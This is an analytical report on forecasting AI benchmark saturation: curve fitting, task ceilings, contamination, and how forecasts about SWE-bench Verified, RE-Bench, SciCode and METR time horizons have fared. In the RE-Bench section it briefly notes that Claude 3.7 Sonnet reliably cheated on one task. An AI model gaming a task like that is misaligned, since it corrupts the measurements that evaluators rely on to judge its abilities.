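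The models may also have seen the original programs in training, because the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed on others that had them, so memorisation alone can't explain the results. Epoch AI accepts that it may have helped. For instance, a model could have learned how gotree's code is organised even if it couldn't reproduce the code.

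Future scores on Epoch AI's regular leaderboard won't be directly comparable with those in the launch paper because the set-up is different. The leaderboard drops the small programs, which every model could rebuild, and gives agents up to 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, while most attempts in the paper were limited to 1 billion. Removing easy tasks should lower scores and a higher token limit should raise them, so a leaderboard score above or below 56% wouldn't by itself show a change in ability.

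The larger budget could matter a lot. Before the release, Adamczewski guessed that more tokens might be enough for programs of around 100,000 lines, though he felt very uncertain. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. He said agents could keep going that long because the exact specification let them measure their own progress.

### The benchmarks side by side

The benchmarks with larger tasks don't simply continue a scale of difficulty that begins with SciCode. The table lists them by how much the model has to build, starting with CORE-Bench, which requires no new scientific program:

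| Benchmark | Size | What the model receives | What it must produce | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 tasks | A paper's code | Answers about the results | Comparison with expected answers |
| MMSciCode | 624 functions | Formulas, description and surrounding code | One function | Unit tests |
| ScienceAgentBench | 44 listed examples | A request for a data analysis | One program file | Not fully objective |
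| AstaBench | More than 2,400 problems | Research questions, data or ideas | Answers, code, analyses or whole projects | Varies; a language model for whole projects |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | A paper without its code | A code repository and results | Rubric applied by a language model |
| MirrorCode | 25 programs | Documentation, example tests and a running original | A complete program | Exact match on every test |

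The available scores count different things, so a higher percentage in one row doesn't mean that its tasks are easier.

| Benchmark | Earlier or simpler result | Best later result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 42.2% | 95.5% | Harness and grading, with the same model |
| MMSciCode | 55.6% | 88.8% (people with reference material: 86.7%) | An agent harness, with the same model |
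| AstaBench, overall | About 53% (August 2025) | 58.0% (April 2026) | Models and agent |
| MirrorCode | About 30% (estimate for models from mid-2025) | 56% (June 2026) | Models |

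## How scores are extrapolated to saturation

To forecast when a benchmark will saturate, a researcher fits a curve to its past scores and extends the curve until it levels off. Epoch AI did this for SWE-bench and RE-Bench. The forecast date depends on both the past scores and the maximum score the researcher assumes is possible.

### The procedure step by step

Epoch AI chose benchmarks relevant to a field of research and collected scores from leaderboards and model announcements. It kept only models that were plausibly the best when they came out, and rescaled their scores so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect performance gets 1. It then fitted a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve to the scores over calendar time and drew a 90% prediction interval around it, which should contain nine out of ten new record scores if the curve and its assumptions are right.

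Rescaling matters mostly for multiple-choice tests. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average, so a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60%. Nobody passes a SciCode test by guessing, so its scale still starts at 0%. The top of the scale is normally 100%, or 1.5 for RE-Bench, whether or not a flawless solver could reach it.

Extrapolations use calendar time as a proxy for everything that makes models better. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's release date reflects both better algorithms and more computing power. Release dates are also public, whereas most developers of leading models no longer disclose how much computing power they used in training. But a curve fitted to release dates doesn't show when progress in algorithms or growth in computing power speeds up or slows down.

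### The sigmoid curve

The usual formula is

$$S(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where:

- $S(t)$ is the predicted record score at time *t*
- *L* is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never quite reaches
- $t_0$ is the midpoint, the time at which the score is half of *L* and rising fastest
- *k* is the growth rate. At the midpoint, the score rises by $kL/4$ per unit of time.

Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

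$$\ln\frac{S}{L - S} = k(t - t_0)$$

The left side is the logit, the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its distance from the ceiling. Given *L*, two scores are enough to determine *k* and $t_0$. Epoch AI's rescaling in effect sets *L* to 100%, which leaves only *k* and $t_0$ to estimate.

### Two scores and two ceilings

Suppose the record on a hypothetical benchmark is 30%, and a year later it is 46%. If the ceiling is 100%, the logits are

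$$\ln\frac{30}{70} = -0.847, \qquad \ln\frac{46}{54} = -0.160$$

The logit rose by 0.687 in a year, so *k* = 0.687. A score of 95% has a logit of ln(95/5) = 2.944, and the curve gets there after

$$\frac{2.944 + 0.847}{0.687} \approx 5.5 \text{ years.}$$

Now suppose that 35% of the tasks reject correct answers, so the ceiling is 65%. The same two scores give

$$\ln\frac{30}{35} = -0.154, \qquad \ln\frac{46}{19} = 0.884$$

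and *k* = 1.038. The logit at 95% of the ceiling, a score of 61.75%, is again 2.944. The curve reaches it after

$$\frac{2.944 + 0.154}{1.038} \approx 3.0 \text{ years}$$

and never passes 65%. The lower ceiling makes saturation come sooner because the models have already covered more of the distance.

| Years after the first score | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 65% |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9.8% | 6.3% |
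| −1 | 17.7% | 15.1% |
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 61.8% |
| 5 | 93.0% | 64.6% |

Both curves rise by about 17 points a year at their steepest. They differ by only three or four points in the two earlier years, so even a forecaster who also had those years' scores would struggle to choose between them. SciCode scores changed by almost as much when Hu and colleagues accepted either of two library versions.

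### What a few scores can't settle

Early scores contain very little information about the ceiling. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is approximately

$$S(t) \approx L e^{-kt_0} \times e^{kt}$$

Doubling *L* and moving $t_0$ later by $\ln 2/k$ leaves this expression unchanged. With *k* = 0.687, that is a delay of one year. A forecaster can therefore estimate the growth rate from early scores but can't tell a ceiling of 50% from one of 100%. The difference only shows once growth slows, when the forecast is less useful.

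Small errors in the scores also change the forecast greatly. In the example, the curve with a 100% ceiling would reach 95% after 4.9 years if the second score were 48% instead of 46%, and after 6.3 years if it were 44%.

The S-shape is also an assumption. A Gompertz curve is S-shaped too, but it slows more gradually as it nears the ceiling. Fitted to the same two scores with the same 100% ceiling, it reaches 95% in 7.2 years, while a straight line reaches it in 4.1 years. All three fit two scores perfectly, and even a longer series might not show which fits best until the scores were high.

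Keeping only record-setting models leaves few points to fit. Fitting a curve with two unknowns to five records leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter around it. Records are also partly luck. Suppose equally good models take a test on which chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 points. On average, the best of five will score 2.3 points above their true level, and the best of twenty 3.7 points above it. The record can therefore rise simply because more developers take part.

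More seriously, the filter discards evidence of a plateau. If ten new models in a row fail to beat the record, none of them enters the fit, and the curve keeps rising from the last record. For example, a fit to SciCode would have excluded GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 56% after Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 59%. A forecaster would do better to fit the records but also plot every strong model, so that a long run of failures stays visible.

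The prediction interval accounts for only some of these problems. Epoch AI calculates it from the scatter of the scores and the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, assuming normally distributed errors. It doesn't account for the possibility that the ceiling or the type of curve is wrong. The assumption of normal errors also works poorly near the top of the scale, where a score can fall well below the curve but can't go above 100%. Epoch AI calls its bands "indicative" and acknowledges that the overall uncertainty is larger. A reader who treats the band as a 90% interval for the saturation date will be overconfident.

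### When most scores are below the ceiling

Epoch AI's reply to the problem of faulty tasks is that most of its data points lie below any ceiling they impose, so the ceiling shouldn't make much difference to the fit. The hypothetical scores of 30% and 46% are a way to check this, since they lie below every ceiling in the table:

| Ceiling | Growth rate *k* | Years to reach 95% of the ceiling | Score at that point |
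|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 5.5 | 95% |
| 95% | 0.71 | 5.2 | 90% |
| 90% | 0.74 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 4.2 | 76% |
| 65% | 1.04 | 3.0 | 62% |

If 5 to 10% of the tasks are faulty, the range Epoch AI has cited for SWE-bench Verified, the projected saturation date moves by 0.3 to 0.6 years. That is less than the effect of a two-point error in one score. If 35% of the tasks are faulty, the date moves by 2.5 years.

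The reply also holds up better for low scores than for middling ones. With scores of 5% and 9%, *k* would be 0.63 with a ceiling of 100% and 0.66 with a ceiling of 65%, so the fit would barely change. But a saturation forecast depends on where the curve levels off, and the two ceilings are still 35 points apart.

SciCode is close to the bad case because its estimated ceiling for most models is between about 60% and the high 60s. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would expect the hypothetical record to reach 77% in the third year, and would probably blame the models when it stopped in the low 60s. Checking a random sample of the tasks that strong models fail would give a rough value for the ceiling, *L*, before anyone fits a curve. Without that check, publishing several dates, one for each plausible ceiling, is more honest.

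The forecast also depends on the target. With a ceiling of 90% instead of 100%, the hypothetical benchmark saturates about seven months sooner, but scores reach 80% about six months later. Two forecasters using the same curve could therefore disagree about whether a faulty test makes progress look faster or slower, if one is forecasting saturation and the other a fixed score.

### How well scores have followed such curves

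Forecasters usually cite David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) on this question. Epoch AI cites it for the link between computing power and scores, and to support using sigmoid curves as a baseline, particularly once scores have reached the middle of the range. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), Owen's paper also warns that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

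Owen's paper is now mostly of historical interest because it predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and raised many scores from late 2024. The paper supports the idea that benchmark scores follow a pattern, but it does not test whether the pattern holds for later models.

Pimpale and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2025. They took 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks, fitted curves to the older models' scores, and predicted those of the newer ones. They repeated this three times, adding more models to the fit each time. One method, essentially Epoch AI's, fitted a sigmoid to the record scores against release date. The others used training compute instead of the date, or first predicted a model's general ability and then converted it into a benchmark score.

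They measured general ability in two ways. One was the main pattern shared by scores on several benchmarks. The other was the model's Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. The table shows the typical error for record-setting models (the root mean square error), in percentage points:

| Intermediate step | From release date | From training compute |
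|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Shared pattern across benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |

The type of extrapolation Epoch AI uses was therefore off by about 12 points, and using information from other benchmarks cut the error by a third. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the ranking of the methods is uncertain because few models set records. The six benchmarks also consisted mostly of questions and short problems, not programming projects. Still, an error of 12 points is large for predicting when a benchmark will reach 90 or 95%.

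The test also left out the effort put into the harness, which is a source of error that matters for agents. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple harness, while the best public result with the same model was 62.2%. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for simple harnesses and 87% for the best ones. The gap between these forecasts is more than twice the typical error of any date-based method in the table.

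They also had to choose a maximum score for each benchmark. They used 100% for all of them except RE-Bench, where they used 1.67 instead of Epoch AI's 1.5.

### An index across many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because models score near zero at first and near the ceiling soon afterwards. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, get a longer series by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI publishes an updated version of their measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula is another sigmoid:

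$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. For example, if a benchmark had $D_b = 2$ and $\alpha_b = 2$, a model with a capability of 1.5 would score 27%, and one with a capability of 2.55 would score 75%.

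The scale has no natural zero or unit, since adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, so the method depends on enough models having scores on several of the same benchmarks.

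The formula does not include time. Ho and colleagues plotted the results by date and found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If capability grows steadily at *g* units a year, the record on any one benchmark follows a sigmoid in time with $k = \alpha_b g$. For the invented benchmark, *k* is 2 × 0.55 = 1.1. This is the same curve that Epoch AI uses, but the index estimates the pace of progress from dozens of benchmarks instead of a handful of records on one.

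To test the index as a forecasting tool, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the best models up to September 2024 and compared it with the best models of the following year. The line was slightly too low, probably because of reasoning models, which arrived just after the cutoff. The researchers had deliberately chosen the hardest possible starting date, so a small miss is a fairly good result, though this is only one test over one year.

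The pace may also have changed. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend's slope to change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. From the overall trend, they expect a gain of 1.65 units by October 2028. That gain would take 4.7 years at the earlier rate and 2.4 years at the later one. But their detection method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none, so the change could be partly noise.

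The index rests on the assumption that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well on most benchmarks, but coding is one of the exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability would suggest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimise their models for different things. A forecast for scientific programming could be wrong for the same reason.

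Neither SciCode nor RE-Bench is among the 38 benchmarks, so forecasting either one from the index would first require estimating its difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues caution that if a benchmark depends on unusual skills, it may be better to extrapolate its own scores. They also think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, since few models have done well on them. The lack of high scores also makes it hard to forecast a saturation date from the early part of a curve.

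Faulty tasks also remain a problem because the basic formula assumes that scores can reach 100%. If faulty tasks held scores at 60%, the benchmark would look harder than it is or less responsive to capability. Data from other benchmarks would reduce the effect on the models' index values, but a forecast for the faulty benchmark would still be wrong. Ho and colleagues name high error rates as a limitation and suggest using a selection of reliable benchmarks, provided that enough models have been tested on them.

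The precision of such indices also varies greatly between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a capability number for each of 782 models to track the price of AI services. The median standard error is 0.135 on its scale, but the largest is 3.337, about 25 times as big. It pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that came on sale in the same month. This makes sense for a price index, but it could cause a forecaster to miss a sudden jump in capability when a new model has few scores.

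### Time horizons

METR replaced the abstract scale with human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. They estimate it from

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

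where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In an invented case with β = 0.6 for each doubling of task length, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour ones. Its horizon for 80% success would be about 12 minutes. That is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

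The original suite had 170 tasks, ranging from one-second actions to 30-hour projects. It included the seven RE-Bench tasks, which Kwa and colleagues converted to pass or fail by setting the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days on average (95% interval: 166 to 240 days).

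A time horizon has no maximum, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess one. Going from 110 minutes to one working month (167 hours) takes about 6.5 doublings. That would take 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling, or 2.5 years at the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024 alone. They projected that models would reach the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Even when a metric has no maximum score, the forecast depends on which curve is fitted. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's data and predicts that progress will soon level off, whereas METR's exponential curve keeps rising. The sigmoid fits past data more closely, but it has more adjustable parameters, and the paper says the comparison isn't rigorous. METR's plot still showed exponential growth when its last point appeared in May 2026, which makes a very early plateau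 less likely but doesn't rule out a later one.

A straight-line extrapolation also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans is an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results for 26 AI models on METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line in the logarithm of human time. The curve is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI models than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

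Some of the growth since GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes, may come from models crossing this easy, flat region. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they find that difficulty rises almost in a straight line outside the region. Their result is mainly a reason not to read much into trends that start or end inside that region. Forecasts for week-long tasks also depend on whether the line stays straight beyond the tasks in the suite, which is harder to establish.

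Human time is also an imprecise unit, because it depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues compared two groups on METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. That gap is equivalent to 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 1.3 to 2.4 years on the long-run trend. The same uncertainty would affect scientific software. A specialist in optical traps might write the nanoparticle Hamiltonian in minutes, while a good programmer from another field might need days to derive it.

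Nguyen and Fithian report that the human times for 29% of the tasks in the enlarged suite are expert estimates, because METR had no valid timings for them. In the original suite, about 12% were estimates.

The method becomes unreliable when agents succeed at most of the longest tasks, so a task suite can saturate even though a time horizon has no upper limit. Suppose a suite's 20 hardest tasks each take a person 8 hours. With β = 0.6, an agent that solves 18 of them has an estimated horizon of about 100 hours, and one that solves 19 has an estimated horizon of 240 hours. One extra task more than doubles the estimate, and the suite contains no 100-hour task to check it against.

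Longer tasks would solve this, but timing them would take many hours of skilled work. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, so a single 100-hour task would take about 400 hours to time. Scientists would have to do that work for a suite of scientific software tasks.

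## How the forecasts have fared so far

Epoch AI expected models to solve SWE-bench in 2026 and RE-Bench in 2027, and to write complex scientific software from natural language by 2030. As of October 2026, only the SWE-bench forecast can be judged. Other forecasters also predicted dates or scores for SWE-bench and RE-Bench, and several of those forecasts have reached their target dates.

### SWE-bench Verified reaches 93.9%

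When Epoch AI charted SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the best models scored a little over 70%. Progress soon slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a gain from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026.

In April, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos system card preview* had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and hadn't been sure that 93.9% was possible.

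Judged by the score alone, Epoch AI's forecast appears correct. Epoch AI didn't specify what score would count as "solved", but Anthropic's figure of 93.9% is within the ceiling of 90 to 95% implied by Epoch AI's estimate of faulty problems. The figure would also qualify for Epoch AI's chart, which includes scores from model announcements. However, OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark by April.

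### Why OpenAI withdrew its own benchmark

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to filter out faulty problems in the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers per problem, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged.

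OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests require details of the original programmer's solution. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. In one case the tests cover three bugs and the description covers one.
- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

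That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A solver that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The true share of faulty problems could be higher, because OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3. But a model can still score above 83.6%, since it can pass some faulty tests by using the same function name as the original programmer. Claude Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82.

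Some of those passes may come from training on the problems and their fixes, which are in public code repositories that many developers use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests need a parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software release introduced that parameter.

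OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of at least some problems. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't say how many problems each model could reproduce, so the effect on scores is unknown. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

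Anthropic argues in its model's system card that exposure doesn't explain the gains, according to *SWE-bench*, a third-party summary. Anthropic used a Claude model as the auditor, so the check wasn't independent. Results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 public problems, are more persuasive. The summary lists scores of 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 53.4% for the comparison model, and OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of exposure on that benchmark. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real, even if 93.9% overstates it.

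Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. Its February 2026 upgrade to its own harness raised scores significantly, so measurements from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable. The 2026 forecast of the score was accurate, but the score had become poor evidence that models can repair software.

### AI 2027 and a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) treats saturation of RE-Bench as a milestone on the way, and defines it as an average score of 1.5 at a cost no higher than a human's for the same task. It estimates that this score would beat about 95% of the human attempts. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored roughly 0.6, and the median person scored 0.66 after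 eight hours.

The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores. They assumed the unknown maximum score was normally distributed around 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Moving the maximum by 0.25 changed the forecast date by around half a year. The curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026, which they thought was slightly too fast because the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new record.

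Jurkovic's personal forecast had an 80% interval from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's had one from September 2025 to January 2031. Both used lognormal distributions. If the distributions start in April 2025, the medians are about December 2025 for Jurkovic and October 2026 for Lifland.

The latest public score is 1.27, which Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Jurkovic's median date has passed without a reported score of 1.5, but his interval runs for a few more weeks and Lifland's for years. Newer models may have reached 1.5 without anyone publishing the result. A logistic curve through 0.6 in April 2025 and 1.27 in February 2026 would reach 1.5 around June 2026 if its maximum is set at 2.0, or around August if it is set at 1.67.

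This calculation is rough because the two scores come from different versions of the test. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, leaving out the Scaling Law Experiment, where a model can succeed by luck, and Restricted MLM Architecture, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. Google DeepMind allows 32 hours per task instead of 16 and leaves out two different tasks, so the versions have only three tasks in common.

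Epoch AI's forecast of 2027 is more cautious than the dates alone suggest, because it is a year later than theirs and also sets an easier target. Its curve approaches 1.5 without reaching it, so "solved" must mean a slightly lower score, such as 1.35 (90% of the maximum) or 1.43 (95%). The forecast is still unresolved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was already most of the way to that target.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters revised their dates

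The later revisions mainly concern the period after RE-Bench is saturated. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In one model, they started from the date of RE-Bench saturation and added time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and work without ready-made tests. In May 2025, after feedback, Lifland moved this model's median from 2028 to 2030. He moved the median of a second model, which extrapolates time horizons, from 2027 to 2029.

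AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. SWE-bench Verified was one of the clearest misses. The scenario's forecast for mid-2025 was 85%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. By early 2026, Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s, and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo expected it in 2029.

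The time-horizon forecast was about right if judged by the April 2025 model, but much too fast if judged by the curve the forecasters published, which contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

### What the surveys predicted

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest website asked people to predict benchmark scores for 31 December 2025. Epoch AI later compared the answers of 421 forecasters with the results. The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, compared with a record of about 0.6 at the time, and the outcome was 1.13. For SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%.

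The RE-Bench forecast was impressively accurate, given that it predicted a score would nearly double in a year. The survey's organisers settled the question at 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind later gave 1.04, but both figures are close to the forecast of 1.1. The match is partly luck, though, because Gemini 3 Pro had scores on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested.

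On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the page *Best normalized RE-Bench score at end of 2025* (2024) shows a lower estimate of 0.933, from only 16 forecasters. Lifland and Jurkovic mention a paper with a more cautious forecast, in which the score doesn't reach 1 until 2027. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 1 in November 2025.

The survey attracted people who expected fast AI progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. That half did about as well as those who expected it later. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project ranked 41st and 16th of 413 overall, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did worst relative to other forecasters on RE-Bench, because they expected faster progress than occurred.

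A few respondents predicted scores that may not be possible. Their forecasts were above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculated by averaging the estimated maximum for each task. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) put the maximum at around 2.0, so respondents who relied on that figure could reasonably have predicted scores above 1.82.

Besides RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark questions covered cybersecurity, computer use and mathematics. None covered scientific programming, so the good forecast for RE-Bench only indirectly supports Epoch AI's 2030 claim.

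### A forecast that looked out of date within weeks

On 14 January 2026, a forecaster who has since joined METR predicted what the longest 50% time horizon for software tasks would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and she raised that a little because recent progress looked faster.

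The following month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that agents' time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

She had good reasons to revise upwards, but the new measurement was weak evidence for any particular number. Its 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She also relied on examples from outside the suite, such as agents writing a browser or a C compiler from very precise specifications.

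Her forecast is open until the end of 2026 and may never be clearly resolved. She doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure agents through the year, and she made her 100-hour guess conditional on somebody being able to measure it.

### Three ways to call SciCode solved

Epoch AI listed SciCode as evidence for its 2030 claim without giving it a date or threshold. The corrected version by Hu and colleagues now allows three readings of "solved", and the same generation of models gets different verdicts:

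| Version of the test | Best subproblem score | Best main-problem score | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with background | 60.3% | 26.6% | No, though probably near its ceiling |
| Corrected, with background | 98.3% | 92.2% | Yes for subproblems, nearly for main problems |
| Corrected, without background | 82.6% | 65.6% | No |

Models have not reached 90% on the original test, even counting an unconfirmed score of 66.9% from autumn 2026. On the corrected test with background, they reached 90% less than a year after Epoch AI published its forecast. If "difficult (but well-defined) scientific programming problems" means problems that come with their equations, Epoch AI's forecast was several years too cautious.

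The forecast remains open when models aren't given the background. This setting is closer to Epoch AI's broader wording, since a scientist who describes a program in plain language may not supply the derivation. The best score might already be higher than the table shows, because Hu and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model with the background, without it. The scores also come from a single period, so we can't use them to project whether four more years will be enough.

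The verdict on Epoch AI's forecast depends on which version of the test is used, so a grader shouldn't choose the version by the answer it gives. Epoch AI couldn't have named the corrected test, which didn't exist in September 2025, but its narrow claim fits that test with background best. By that measure, the claim has come true for single functions and short chains of them. The broader claim about complex software remains unsettled, because even SciCode's main problems are short programs.

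### Wrong pace, wrong ceiling, no result

The table lists the dated forecasts with their outcomes as of October 2026:

| Forecaster and date | Benchmark and threshold | Forecast | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | SWE-bench solved; no score given | 2026 | 93.9% in April 2026 | Hit on the score, but the test is flawed |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | RE-Bench solved; just under 1.5 | 2027 | 1.27 in February 2026 | Open |
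| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Scientific software; no score given | By 2030 | Depends on the reading of SciCode | Open |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | RE-Bench at 1.5 | 2026 | 1.27 in February 2026 | Open |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified at 85% | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey, around end of 2024 | RE-Bench score at end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
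| AI Digest survey, around end of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified score at end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026, best harness | 87% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Metaculus, opened December 2024 | RE-Bench score at end of 2025 | 0.933 | 1.13 | Too low |
| METR forecaster, January 2026 | Time horizon at end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Open; she now expects over 100 |

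Some forecasts got the pace wrong, and models reached the predicted score later than expected. AI 2027 predicted 85%, which models passed between late February and April 2026, roughly nine months late. They reached the survey's 88% only two to four months late. These errors look larger in percentage points than in time because the score rose abruptly.

More time doesn't help a forecast that assumes too high a maximum score. A forecast of 90% on the original SciCode would probably be wrong for any year, even though models could write nearly all the code, unless they learned the curators' conventions or the answers leaked.

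The two errors can be hard to tell apart while scores are flat. When scores on SWE-bench Verified stopped rising near 81%, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were the cause, since it estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's audit then made a ceiling in the low 80s look likely. The 93.9% score in April shows that 81% wasn't a firm limit, but exposure to the problems in training could have raised models' scores above what a solver without that exposure would get.

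A benchmark can also drop out of use before it settles a forecast. That nearly happened with SWE-bench Verified, and its replacement, SWE-bench Pro, didn't last long either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, after which OpenAI began auditing it for faults too. RE-Bench has had no new public score since February, although newer models have come out.

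Missing results can distort forecasters' collective record. Developers and evaluators have less reason to keep running a test once models do very well on it, so forecasts of rapid saturation may go ungraded just when they are about to come true. Five forecasts in the table have clear outcomes, and three of them were too optimistic. This is weak evidence that forecasters expect progress too soon, because the five are mostly for the end of 2025 or earlier and leave out the months in 2026 when scores rose fastest.

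## What solved benchmarks say about scientific software in practice

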